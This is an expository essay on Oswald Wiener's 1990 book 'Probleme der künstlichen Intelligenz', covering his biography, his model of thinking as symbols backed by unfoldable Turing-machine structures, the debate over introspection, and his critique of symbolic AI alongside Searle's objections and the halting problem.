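# Oswald Wiener's Probleme der künstlichen Intelligenz (1990) and its arguments

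## The book, its author and the artificial intelligence of 1990

*Probleme der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("Problems of Artificial Intelligence") is a short German book by the Austrian writer and cyberneticist Oswald Wiener (1935–2021). Peter Weibel edited it, and the Berlin publisher Merve published it in 1990. According to a reviewer for the Dutch magazine Mediamatic, Wiener agrees with the AI researchers of his day that human thinking works with symbols, and sees no fundamental obstacle to machines doing the same. He criticises the researchers for leaving out the structure behind a symbol in a person's mind, which the thinker can unfold when the symbol alone is not enough. The programs of the time had only the symbols. To find those structures, researchers would have to observe their own thinking, a method that most academic psychologists had long ago given up.

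### From the Vienna Group to computer science

Wiener came to the subject from experimental poetry. Between 1954 and 1959 he belonged to the Vienna Group, a circle of avant-garde writers, and Austria-Forum's encyclopedia entry *Wiener, Oswald* credits him with formulating the group's theoretical principles. The members read Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* together and were at first enthusiastic about its logical treatment of language. The literary scholar Roman Mikuláš writes in *Oswald Wieners interdiskursive Produktionspraxis* (2020) that by 1958 they were discussing Wittgenstein's later philosophy and clearly saw the weaknesses of the formal approach.

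In 1959 Wiener destroyed all his literary work, as the Austrian broadcaster ORF reported in its obituary, *Sprachexperimentator Oswald Wiener ist tot*, and over the following years he worked as a computer specialist at the Vienna branch of the office-machine maker Olivetti. He told the interviewer Hans-Christian Dany, in *Science and barbarism go very well together*, that he had wanted the exact opposite of an artist's life and that he learned the principles of programming at Olivetti. Sources differ slightly on the dates. According to Austria-Forum, he headed the data-processing department from 1959 to 1967. Nils Röller (2019) writes in *Oswald's Hubble* that he built it up from 1959 to 1966, though a chronology in the same essay starts his data-processing years in 1958. The CV printed with a lecture abstract by Wiener (2008) doesn't settle the dates, because it groups data processing with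 his later years as a restaurateur. By any of these dates, he spent at least seven years in the computer business, well before he wrote a book on machine intelligence.

By his own account, he grew sick of the job after a year. He started writing the novel that made his name, *die verbesserung von mitteleuropa, roman* ("the improvement of central europe, a novel"), which came out as a book in 1969. An appendix describes the bio-adapter, a "happiness suit" that encloses a person, simulates the outside world and replaces the body piece by piece with circuitry until only a consciousness remains. The reviewer for Mediamatic treats the device as a thought experiment about knowledge, and thinks Wiener asks the question that follows from it in the 1990 book, whether machines could also take over the brain's work.

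The novel also contains an essay of notes on the bio-adapter, in which Wiener was already writing about artificial intelligence. In a foreword that Mikuláš quotes, Rolf Herken, who later edited Wiener's theoretical writings, points out that Wiener had dealt with heuristic programming, artificial neural networks and evolutionary programming as early as 1965. Wiener described the change in his interests as gradual. He had trained himself to notice how language and other media restrict what people can think, and in doing so came to see the individual process of understanding as the deeper problem.

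After a scandal over a performance at Vienna University in 1968, Wiener moved to Berlin, where he ran a bar and restaurant and later returned to studying. Röller writes that he studied mathematics and information science at the Technical University in Berlin from 1979 to 1983, while ORF reports that he studied these subjects by distance learning at the Technical University in Vienna. Röller's version is probably more reliable, because he took his dates from a literary lexicon entry by Thomas Eder, who worked closely on Wiener's theories, while the ORF piece is a short news item from the day Wiener's death became known. In 1989 Austria gave Wiener its Grand State Prize for Literature. So when the book on AI appeared a year later, most people who knew his name knew it from literature.

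### What kind of text it is

Descriptions of the form of *Probleme der künstlichen Intelligenz* differ. Mikuláš calls it an *Aufsatz*, a single essay or article, while at least one reference listing has it as "essays". Daniel Irrgang, who introduced Röller's piece for the journal *Interface Critique*, quotes a sentence from what he calls a 1990 lecture and gives the Merve book as its source.

These descriptions can be reconciled. The Mediamatic reviewer cites passages from page 10 to page 147, too long a span for one talk, so if Wiener did deliver the text as a lecture, either he expanded it for print or Weibel combined it with other pieces. The first seems a little more likely because the reviewer follows what reads as one continuous argument. But this inference rests on a review, and other readers may have had better grounds for using the plural.

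The same citations show roughly what the book contains and in what order. Wiener starts with cognitive psychology, which he mocks on page 10 as the sort of anthropology that Martians might practise. By page 37 he is discussing the perception of similarity, whose basis he cannot find by observing himself. Around page 68 he discusses how an organism picks out regularities in its surroundings. Page 85 deals with the illusion of intelligence that programs create, and page 87 with the mathematical proof that no single procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). On page 97 he states what would persuade him that a machine thinks as he does. On page 118 he mentions generative mechanisms deeper than those in Noam Chomsky's linguistics, and on page 147 he describes reality as a dream that the senses regulate.

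Wiener kept working on the same questions afterwards. In 1996 the scientific publisher Springer published his collection *Schriften zur Erkenntnistheorie* ("Writings on Epistemology") in a series on computer culture, and Herken included the old notes on the bio-adapter. Two years later, Wiener and the computer scientists Manuel Bonik and Robert Hödicke published an introductory textbook on Turing machines.

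### Artificial intelligence in the late 1980s

In 1990, artificial intelligence was about thirty-five years old as a field. Seising (2023), in *Geschichten der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, traces its name to a 1955 funding application in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester proposed a summer of research at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that someone could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. Wiener did not dispute this, but he doubted that anyone had yet produced such a description.

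At the Dartmouth meeting in 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic by transforming formulas according to fixed rules. Twenty years later they generalized the idea behind such programs into the symbol-processing hypothesis, which holds that intelligence consists in manipulating symbols by rules, and that a suitable computer can do this as well as a brain. A symbol here is a physical pattern, such as a word in a computer's memory, that can stand for something else and that a program can copy, compare and combine with others. Newell and Simon took symbol processing to be both sufficient and necessary for general intelligence, so a machine with the right program would be intelligent, and anything intelligent, including a person, would turn out to be a symbol processor.

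By the 1980s the field's commercial hopes rested largely on expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's knowledge in the form of rules. One example is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. One of its several hundred rules was, in effect, that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. To find out whether a patient's organism was *Bacteroides*, the program looked up the rules with that conclusion and treated each of their conditions as a new question. It settled these questions with further rules where it had any, and otherwise asked the doctor. If all three conditions of the *Bacteroides* rule held, the program recorded the conclusion and combined its weight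 with those from other rules.

The method worked well within its narrow field. But MYCIN treated "rod" as a string of letters that either matched another string or did not. The program had nothing from which it could work out what a rod looks like or why a bacterium's shape matters. Wiener calls a sign "flat" when the program has nothing further to call up about it.

Seising describes how AI in West Germany met years of rejection at the universities before it became an accepted part of computer science and received generous public funding. Important research areas there in the 1970s and 1980s included automated theorem proving, language and image processing, and expert systems. Researchers were also interested in cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists and others, many of whom took thinking to be a kind of computation. A committee in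 Munich met every month for about a decade to discuss how AI and cognitive science were related. A German reader interested in these fields in 1990 would have found Wiener's topic familiar, though not his treatment of it.

Research on a rival approach, neural networks, had dwindled after the 1960s but revived in the mid-1980s, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and others showed how to train networks with several layers. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. A training procedure adjusts these connections, example by example, until the network gives the right outputs, without anyone writing rules for it. What the network has learned is spread over thousands of connection strengths, and no single symbol stands for "rod". Today's language models descend from this work and owe little to MYCIN. Wiener knew of the approach and later counted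 the idea of "distributed information" among the errors of twentieth-century cognitive science, along with AI based on logic. But in the passages of the 1990 book that Mediamatic reports, the programs he criticises are symbolic ones.

### Behaviourism

Wiener described what had gone wrong in AI as behaviourism, an approach that John B. Watson launched in American psychology in the 1910s. Behaviourists treat a person or animal as a "black box". They record only observable inputs and outputs and look for laws that connect the two, leaving inner processes aside.

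Experiments done at Würzburg in the early twentieth century illustrate the difference. Psychologists gave trained subjects a task, such as naming the class to which a thing belongs, then a word such as "cat", and wrote down what the subjects reported experiencing as they arrived at an answer. A strict behaviourist would keep the answer, "animal", and perhaps the time it took, but discard the report. In the introduction to Eder and Raab's *Selbstbeobachtung* (2015), a volume on Wiener's psychology of thinking, Thomas Raab blames behaviourism for self-observation's loss of academic respect. He also thinks behaviourism influenced the methods of cognitive psychology, linguistics, neuroscience and AI. Raab belongs to Wiener's circle, so he is hardly a neutral source. Many cognitive scientists would object that their field began as a revolt against behaviourism because they wanted to discuss mental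 processes.

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if its written answers to a person's questions pass for a human's. Such a test depends only on outputs. In the notes to his 1969 novel, Wiener called cybernetics, the science of control and feedback in machines and organisms, the fulfilment of behaviourism. Mikuláš explains that he did so because the black-box method allows even an organism's inner "state" to be understood only as a relation between input and output.

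### The Turing machine

Wiener instead wanted a description of the inner process itself, and he took his model for it from Turing too. In 1936 Turing had devised an imaginary machine to define what it means to calculate by following fixed rules. The computer scientist J. A. Makowsky, in *Zen oder die Kunst eine Turing Maschine zu warten*, reproduces the definition from Wiener's 1998 textbook. The machine has a finite alphabet of signs and a finite number of states, including a starting state and at least one end state. It works on a tape with no fixed limit to its length, divided into fields that each have room for one sign. For each combination of current state and sign under the reading head, a table of rules specifies everything the machine does next.

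The following table fully specifies a machine that adds one to a binary number. The machine starts in the state "carry", with its head on the last digit.

| State | Sign read | Sign written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | left | end |
| carry | blank | 1 | left | end |

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary notation. The machine starts in the state "carry" and reads the last 1. This state and sign select the first line of the table, so the machine replaces the 1 with 0, moves one field to the left and remains in "carry". After this first step the tape holds 1010. The second step does the same with the next 1 and leaves 1000. In the third step the machine finds a 0, writes 1 and goes into its end state. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. The table contains nothing about numbers or addition, and the process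 is arithmetic only to someone who knows how to read the tape.

This simple machine can carry out any calculation that a modern computer can, given the right table and enough tape and time. Most computer scientists believe that such machines can carry out every procedure that anyone could follow by fixed rules. So if thinking is a mechanical process, as Wiener assumed, it should be possible in principle to write down its tables. According to Mediamatic, the purpose of self-observation in the 1990 book was to describe what the observer notices in his own thinking in something like the form of a Turing machine. By 1996, according to Eder and Raab's volume, Wiener had defined a structure as a Turing machine that generates a string of signs or accepts one, meaning that it can recognise the string as fitting its rules.

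## Wiener's model of thought: symbols and the structures behind them

### Self-observation as a method

A researcher needs a way to identify the steps of thinking before writing them down as a table of rules. Wiener used self-observation and, according to Mediamatic, thought it was exactly what the sterile theory of intelligence needed. He also held that researchers who distrusted self-observation already relied on it, because every scientific theory, including every psychological one, ultimately rests on it.

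This last claim is easier to defend for psychology than for science in general. A psychologist who designs an experiment on remembering knows what the word means partly from his own case, and without that he would hardly know what to test. A physicist who reads a thermometer also depends on having experiences, but he doesn't need to describe them, and a wrong description wouldn't affect the physics. So the claim gives some support to self-observation as a source of concepts and hypotheses. It doesn't show that people's reports about their own thinking are accurate, which is what critics of the method dispute.

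The fullest account of how to practise self-observation comes from Wiener's circle in 2015, twenty-five years after the book, and the practice may have changed in that time. In the introduction to Eder and Raab's volume, Raab writes that Wiener found the old Würzburg tasks too easy, because naming the class a cat belongs to, for example, takes no productive thinking. A suitable task requires conscious effort. The observer keeps his attention on the task and notices whatever else turns up, much as one notices things at the edge of the visual field. Raab advises against chasing results and recommends feeling like a beginner, which may be why trained psychologists often find the method hard.

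One task of this kind, though not one of Wiener's, is to imagine a wooden cube painted red and sawn into 27 equal small cubes, and to work out how many of these have exactly two red faces. There are twelve, one in the middle of each edge of the large cube. Most people don't know this by heart and have to go round the cube in their imagination. While doing so they can notice in what order they take the edges, whether they group them into top, sides and bottom, and where they lose track. Wiener was interested in features like these, and would not have cared much whether the red was bright or the cube reminded the observer of a toy.

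Röller quotes one of Wiener's own notes from the 2015 volume, in which Wiener, half asleep, is thinking about leaving his books behind. He gradually becomes aware of a movement that seems to have been going on outside him for some time. Then he realises that he is cutting something and pressing down on it. He recognises the movement as one of his hand, but is not certain what kind of movement it is, or perhaps which hand is making it. He is aware of the movement before most of the details that a picture of a man cutting would need.

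### The screen and the mechanisms behind it

Mediamatic's reviewer presents the model as a description of "machine w", which is Wiener himself, so it is hard to tell how much of the vocabulary comes from the book. Whatever w is aware of appears on a screen, and anything not spelled out there is unconscious. Behind the screen, many modules exchange signals. Gauges in the body register a full stomach or a mood and write symbols for them on the screen. The senses supply pictures of the surroundings and memory supplies others, but w can no longer clearly tell them apart once they are on the screen. Although w can do a few things in parallel, the symbols mostly seem to come one after another. Impulses can go out to the muscles or turn into "internal gestures" that w uses to manipulate the images, for instance to turn the cube round.

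A supporter of the symbol-processing hypothesis could agree with nearly everything up to this point, but Wiener has a different view of what a symbol is. For him, it is a handle by which w moves a structure behind the screen. The structure is a procedure that w has put on hold and can expand if necessary.

In the cube task, the word "cube" and perhaps a faint sketch are enough to understand the sentence about painting it, but to answer the question the thinker has to call up the procedure that produces the cube's edges and run it. An intermediate result, say "four on top", then goes back onto the screen as a new symbol, and the thinker can move on to the upright edges without keeping the first four in view. Intelligence, as the reviewer summarises Wiener, lies in this movement back and forth between symbols and their structures. The thinker has to unfold some symbols to solve the problem,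 but would never get to the end of a sentence if every symbol had to be unfolded.

The model treats language in the same way. When w speaks, the image-producing apparatus works in the background and guides an output module that finds the words. When w listens or reads, the words retrieve structures and join them into a temporary complex. This is usually routine, but if w can't accept a phrase routinely, the main program calls the image-producing modules in place of the condensed signs. This fits the common experience of following directions to a house without picturing anything until a turn makes no sense.

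Wiener thought all of this was mechanical. He treated words such as "consciousness" and "ego" as shorthand for processes that science can explain. In a passage from page 85 that Mikuláš quotes in German, Wiener writes that his objection to the concept of an algorithm concerns only the determinism of a closed system. He adds that the organism in his metaphor is of course completely determined too. By a closed system he presumably means one whose signs and rules are all fixed in advance. An organism keeps receiving signals from its body and surroundings and can build new structures.

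The pictures are probably the part of the model that has aged worst. Raab reports that by 2000 Wiener had been driven to conclude that there are no inner images in the ordinary sense. Wiener especially criticized the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, who held that people think with picture-like representations. By 2015 the group was moving towards a theory in which imagining something is closer to preparing a movement. The note about cutting fits this later view better than it fits the idea of pictures on a screen. But the idea of a symbol as a handle doesn't depend on the pictures, since a procedure for going round a cube could just as well consist of movements.

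### Folding a chain of symbols

According to Mediamatic, Wiener explained the origin of new structures by proposing that w can search a chain of symbols on the screen for similarities and "fold" it, compressing it into a Turing machine that produces the chain. He considered the construction of such machines under side conditions to be the core of creativity. Here, the side condition is that the machine must produce the given chain.

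The following example is not from Wiener's book. The chain 010101..., continued to 1,000 signs, can be stored as a list of 1,000 entries or as a machine with two working states, A and B, that starts in state A on an empty tape.

| State | Sign read | Sign written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blank | 0 | right | B |
| B | blank | 1 | right | A |

In the first step the machine is in state A and reads a blank, so it writes 0, moves one field to the right and goes into state B. In the second step it writes 1, moves right and returns to A, and the tape holds 01. The third and fourth steps repeat the first two, so the tape then holds 0101 and the machine is back in state A. After 1,000 steps the tape holds the whole chain.

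The machine never reaches an end state, so anyone who wants exactly 1,000 signs must also store the number 1,000, which takes ten binary digits. Two lines and ten digits still take far less space than 1,000 entries. More importantly, the machine continues past the thousandth sign, where the list ends, and writes 0 in the next field and 1 in the one after that. Changing one entry in the table, so that the machine writes 2 instead of 1, alters 500 of the signs. With a small change to the rules, a similar machine could read a chain that someone else has written and stop at the first sign that doesn't fit. Wiener's later definition of a structure covers both the machine that writes and the machine that reads.

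Some chains can't be folded into a much shorter description. If someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and writes down the results as 0s and 1s, there will almost certainly be no description much shorter than the list. There are 2^1000 chains of that length, but fewer than 2^990 descriptions written in 0s and 1s that are more than ten signs shorter, so fewer than one chain in a thousand can have a description that short.

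Wiener, at seventy-nine, gave his own example from physics in an interview with Dany. Once someone has grasped what a harmonic vibration is, he said, they can express their understanding in a formula and derive anything from it. In the simplest case the formula needs only three numbers, for the size of the swing, its frequency and its starting point. It gives the position of the vibrating body at every moment, while a table of measurements gives it only for the moments measured.

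Treating structures as Turing machines made the concept exact but, Raab admits, too rigid for psychology. People's thoughts jump. They learn things over long periods without noticing, and they can see one object under several aspects. Raab thinks the automata in a human being don't simply run through their steps as a program in a digital computer does. Towards the end of his life, Wiener was cautious about how the two halves of his work were related, saying, "I do not aim at a synthesis of introspection and automata theory". Schwarz, Raab and Eder (2023), in *Oswald Wiener's Theory of Thought*, quote him as wanting instead to contrast the two, and to ask which relationships found by introspection one can understand, fairly satisfactorily, as relationships within a formal system.

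### Similarity and regularity

Before anyone can fold 010101..., they have to notice that the pair 01 repeats. Wiener could not explain how this happens. Mediamatic cites page 37 for his view that the perception of similarity takes place behind the screen, out of reach of self-observation. The observer receives only a signal, which they can't localise and can describe only by declaring "similarity". This agrees with ordinary experience, in which someone sees that a face in a crowd looks like a cousin's and only afterwards looks for the reason, perhaps the chin.

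This seriously limits the method. The reviewer calls the perception of similarity one of the central problems of AI and places it at the root of the creative process, but the observer can report only the result of that perception. Self-observation may help describe how a thinker uses a likeness, but it will not provide rules for finding one.

Wiener writes that "Regularities in the world are structures within myself" (p. 68f, as quoted in the English version of the review). In nature everything is closely meshed with everything else, so an observer first has to cut out a piece and treat it as a machine, a symbol or a module. Wiener argues that an organism does this case by case.

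The example of the chain supports him up to a point. Another machine could write the same 1,000 signs and then nothing but 0s. Both machines fit the evidence, so anyone who expects a 0 and then a 1 is relying on something that isn't in the chain. Someone also had to decide that the marks were signs and that there were two kinds of them.

But the observer doesn't supply everything, since chains of coin tosses are hard to fold whoever looks at them. Andrei Kolmogorov and other mathematicians showed in the 1960s that changing the universal machine changes the length of the shortest program for a chain by at most a fixed amount, however long the chain is. This result leaves room for a weaker version of Wiener's claim, in which the world limits which structures will work and the observer settles on one of them.

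### Can people observe their own thinking?

The best-known evidence against self-observation appeared thirteen years before Wiener's book, in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one study, presented to passers-by as a consumer survey, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 people which pair was of the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part.

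They also discuss an older experiment that is closer to the kind of thinking Wiener studied. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier wandered about the room and casually set a cord in motion. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but most had no idea where it had come from. One answer was "It just dawned on me." Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some participants had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found to be useless as a hint. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped and the moving cord had not.

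Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by applying everyday theories about what usually causes what, rather than by consulting a memory of the process. The best evidence is that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment made much the same mistakes as the participants.

Raab dismisses the constant citing of Nisbett and Wilson as the ritual defamation of a method, which doesn't really answer them. Wiener's model, however, already accepts part of their argument. Nisbett and Wilson quote the psychologist George Miller's remark that the result of thinking appears in consciousness but the process does not. In Miller's example, a person asked for their mother's maiden name recalls it but can't say how. Wiener says the same about similarity. His method requires only the weaker assumption that a long piece of thinking, such as counting the edges of a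 cube, leaves intermediate results on the screen.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their studies could not prove people incapable of ever reporting their own thought processes accurately. To test that, an experimenter would have to interrupt a process while it was happening, alert people to watch their thinking, or coach them in introspection. Wiener's circle practised something like the last two, so the study of stocking shoppers does not directly test what trained observers can do. Maier's experiment is more worrying, because its participants were working hard on a problem and still failed to notice the step that mattered most.

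Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, tried to work out which reports researchers can trust. In their model, a person who thinks aloud voices whatever is in short-term memory, and doing so leaves the course of thinking largely unchanged. Errors arise when an experimenter asks about something the person never attended to, such as the position of a pair of stockings, and the person has to infer an answer. They considered it weak evidence if someone says only that they used subgoals to solve a problem, because a person could say this without remembering anything. If the person immediately names particular subgoals, and these suit the problem and agree with other evidence about the solution, the report is much harder to explain unless the person remembers the steps.

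Mediamatic reports the book's charge that AI researchers thought they could do without their inner lives. This is too sweeping, because Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who proposed the symbol-processing hypothesis, had compared the steps of their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, with what a student said aloud while working on the same kind of logic problem. Wiener could have replied that such a protocol records the symbols that pass across the screen, and that a program modelled on it will contain only those. That is a reasonable objection to what Newell and Simon looked for.

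Ericsson and Simon's model also raises a difficulty for Wiener, because they hold that reporting changes a person's thinking when it requires attention to things the person would otherwise ignore. An observer who watches for the order in which he counts edges is doing this. Raab's advice to leave self-observation at the margin of attention may reduce the disturbance, but the observer cannot check this by introspection.

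Hurlburt's *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990), published the same year as Wiener's book, treated the disagreement between these two pairs of researchers as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. Wiener defended introspection later, in a 2008 lecture abstract for the Heinz von Foerster Gesellschaft in Vienna. There he argued against radical critics from Auguste Comte and Johann Friedrich Herbart to Wilhelm Wundt, Watson and many present-day philosophers, but did not mention Nisbett and Wilson. In his view, these critics never deigned to try the method and took their idea of it from its unfortunate name, as if a self were observing itself. This is unfair at least to Wundt, whose Leipzig laboratory used trained observers' reports of simple experiences.

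The abstract's main argument is better. What people observe through introspection depends on their purpose. If they leave "psychic contents" aside and look for formal features that they can reasonably take to be general marks of thinking, they can discuss their findings, and Wiener thought that measuring instruments would then become a realistic prospect. For example, two people who have solved the cube problem can compare the order in which they took the edges, but they could hardly compare the shade of red.

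Agreement between observers is not enough, though. In Nisbett and Wilson's studies, the participants and the outsiders agreed but were both wrong, because they shared the same theories. Members of a small group who have all read Wiener also share a theory. Raab concedes that the early experimenters interpreted their self-observations in such contradictory ways that they split into factions. Comparing the reports with something measured independently would help more. If an observer reports counting the edges in three groups of four, there should be longer pauses between the groups, and the errors should tend to come in particular places.

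Wiener's stated aim in 2008 was fairly modest: to use self-observation to form hypotheses in the psychology of thinking. According to Ericsson and Simon, it is generally accepted that introspection is useful for discovering processes but worthless for verifying them, so Wiener was less of an outsider on this point than he sounded. Raab doesn't look to introspection for verification either, and writes that the only evident proof of the theory would be to rebuild the mechanism in something other than organic tissue.

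Philosophers still disagree about what the stocking study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself. The position of the stockings was a cause of the choice, but a shopper unaware of this may still be able to describe the process of deciding. The article also objects that sceptics equate introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. Both distinctions favour Wiener, who asked observers to describe the course of their thinking, not its causes. They weaken the stocking study as evidence against him, but finding out whether such descriptions are accurate would take experiments with trained observers.

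## What Wiener disputed in AI research, and what he accepted

Wiener believed that a machine could think but that the programs of 1990 did not. He therefore disagreed both with researchers who thought they already had the right kind of program and with philosophers who thought no program could ever be enough. The review in Mediamatic does not mention Newell and Simon, who held the first view, or John Searle, John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who held the second, so it is safer to treat their arguments as the debate around the book than as Wiener's targets. By the end of his life he knew the vocabulary of this debate, since in a passage that Schwarz and colleagues quote, he lists "Physical Symbol Systems" and today's AI among the models he wanted to compare with introspection.

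### Flat symbols

Newell and Simon set out the symbol-processing hypothesis in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976): a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017) objects that nobody has proved this and that terms such as "physical symbol" are questionable. The terms are loose, but Newell and Simon never claimed a proof. They compared their hypothesis to the theory that living things consist of cells, and expected working programs and studies of human problem solving to confirm or refute it.

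Much of the hypothesis's appeal comes from Turing's machines. If thinking follows fixed rules, some symbol system can think, and the remaining work is to find the program. Wiener accepted that thinking follows fixed rules. According to Mediamatic, he also thought the hypothesis was correct about what happens on the screen, where ideas operate on symbols one after another. But he objected to treating the symbols as atoms. He thought that programs for solving problems and acquiring skills worked only with flat symbols and had no overview of the area their problem came from.

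A puzzle that John McCarthy set for theorem-proving programs in the 1960s illustrates what an overview can do. The problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. A program that stores the board as a list of squares and lays dominoes one by one has to work through an enormous number of arrangements. A person may notice that every domino covers one black and one white square, and that the two missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work.

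The charge of flatness is weaker as an objection to the hypothesis itself. In Newell and Simon's definition, a symbol can designate a process, and a system interprets the symbol by carrying out the process. This is close to Wiener's idea of a handle on a structure. Some programs already worked this way, including Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from around 1970, in which words such as "block" and "pick up" called procedures that searched and rearranged a simulated table of toy blocks. Wiener could have replied that the unfolding soon ended, since a block in SHRDLU had a position, a size, a shape and a colour, but no further structure beneath these. The program did have some structures, so this is a fair complaint only about their depth.

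### The programmer's head

Wiener explains on page 85 why such programs nevertheless look intelligent. The activity that impresses people happens in the programmer's head, where the program runs on "the entire apparatus of a de-facto intelligence", in Mediamatic's translation. When a programmer reads a rule about rod-shaped bacteria, the word "rod" reminds him of everything he knows about rods, and he credits the program with that knowledge.

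Replacing every "rod" in MYCIN with "G0047", and every other word with a similar code, separates the two. MYCIN would draw the same conclusions, but a reader could no longer follow them. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had recommended this kind of renaming to his colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), because he thought they were fooling themselves by calling parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". So the criticism was familiar inside the field well before Wiener made it.

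The argument shows that a reader can easily overestimate a program, but not that the program contributes nothing. By the early 1960s Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which improved by playing, could beat Samuel himself, so its good moves can't all have come from his head. Wiener later responded to such cases by saying that machines win differently. In the interview with Dany he said that a computer doesn't need the formula a physicist spent two years finding. It starts from primitive premises and runs a vast number of trials until it gets the same result, which he called replacing intelligence with "the management of exceptions". Here Wiener concedes that the machine does the work and disputes only whether the work is thinking, which is a different objection from the earlier one.

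Wiener thought psychologists made a related mistake. He repeated earlier critics' gibe about Martian anthropologists (p. 10) and added that civil servants would be a better comparison. He said some results of cognitive psychology look as if the psychologists' own AI programs had produced them.

A well-known experiment by Saul Sternberg (1966) shows both the advantages and the limits of studying people from outside. Sternberg gave people a short list of digits to remember, then showed them one digit and timed how quickly they could say whether it had been on the list. Each additional digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds, whether the answer was yes or no. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with every item in turn, continuing even after they find a match. Nobody could have discovered this pattern of response times by watching themselves. But his explanation also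 reads like the description of a simple computer program, and later researchers showed that a process comparing all the items at once could produce the same times. The times alone therefore don't determine the mechanism, and Wiener hoped self-observation would help to identify it.

### Did he think machine intelligence was possible?

Two accounts seem to disagree about whether Wiener thought artificial intelligence was possible in principle. Mediamatic reports that he saw no fundamental obstacle to reproducing human thought on other hardware. Mikuláš writes that, for Wiener, modelling thought with algorithms could never aim to produce higher intelligence, and that success was impossible in principle.

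For the 1990 book, Mediamatic is almost certainly right. The words "excluded in principle" are Mikuláš's own, and the page he cites for the sentence comes from the 1969 novel. He quotes a prediction from that page that success would lead to a "collapse of communication", which is a warning about consequences. He also quotes a passage from the same part of the novel in which cybernetics eventually takes over research and knowledge altogether. The novel's tone makes it risky to treat either passage as a plain statement of belief, but neither rules out intelligent machines.

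The only sentences Mikuláš quotes from *Probleme der künstlichen Intelligenz* are about determinism, and in them Wiener objects to the closed system, not to mechanism. Other evidence also suggests that he had no objection to mechanism. Raab describes the early Wiener as a "transhumanist" before the attitude became fashionable, intent on replacing human beings with technology, and says that he later became more sober. The title of one essay in the 1996 collection translates as "On the goal of epistemology, to build machines that can lie". Mikuláš cites this essay for the view that AI had not got beyond flat formalisms, meaning algorithms that work on linear chains of signs. So Wiener seems to have thought that AI was stuck but that building a thinking machine was a sensible goal.

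### Searle's objection

Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that no program could be enough for a mind. He imagined sitting in a closed room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People pass in questions, and he follows the rulebook to pass out other characters, which the people outside read as perfect answers. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, which appeared in the same year as Wiener's book, he argued more briefly that a program by itself cannot constitute a mind, because programs are purely formal and minds have content.

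Wiener could agree that the man in Searle's Chinese room handles flat symbols. His remedy would be to add machinery that links the character for "cube" to a procedure that constructs a cube and can count its edges. Searle would answer that this procedure is just another rulebook, and that someone who follows it without knowing what the signs stand for learns nothing about cubes. But in Wiener's view, understanding is the ability to run such procedures, so it belongs to the whole arrangement and there is no reason to look for it in the man.

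Materialism alone doesn't decide between Wiener and Searle, because Searle also held that physical processes in the brain cause the mind. But he denied that copying the form of these processes is enough to produce a mind, just as a computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything. Wiener regarded inner images as real and open to neurological investigation, and human beings as finite automata. To conclude that a machine could think, he also had to assume that organisation matters and material doesn't. This assumption is plausible for some mental activities, such as counting, since a machine that correctly counts the edges of a cube has really counted them. It is much less obvious for conscious experience, and calling "consciousness" shorthand for explicable mechanisms assumes what has to be shown.

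Another argument in Searle's 1990 paper is more awkward for Wiener. Searle says that being a computer is not a physical property like mass, because someone has to treat the physical states as signs. Under a generous enough interpretation, even a wall is running a word processor. Wiener also held that an observer has to mark off machines and symbols from their surroundings. But if something is a symbol only because an observer treats it as one, symbol processing can hardly explain how observers came to exist. The best reply is that a table of rules has to hold for every tape the machine might be given. A wall may match one run of a program after the event, but nobody can give it a different input and get the right output. This requirement rules out most arbitrary interpretations, though perhaps not all.

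### The halting problem

Other critics of AI relied on mathematics. Solving the halting problem would require a single procedure that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Such a procedure could, for example, settle Goldbach's conjecture. A program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. The conjecture is true if and only if this program never stops.

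There is no such procedure. If someone had written a checker that solved the problem, it would be easy to write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If the checker's answer is yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of the checker's answer, so the checker can't have solved the problem.

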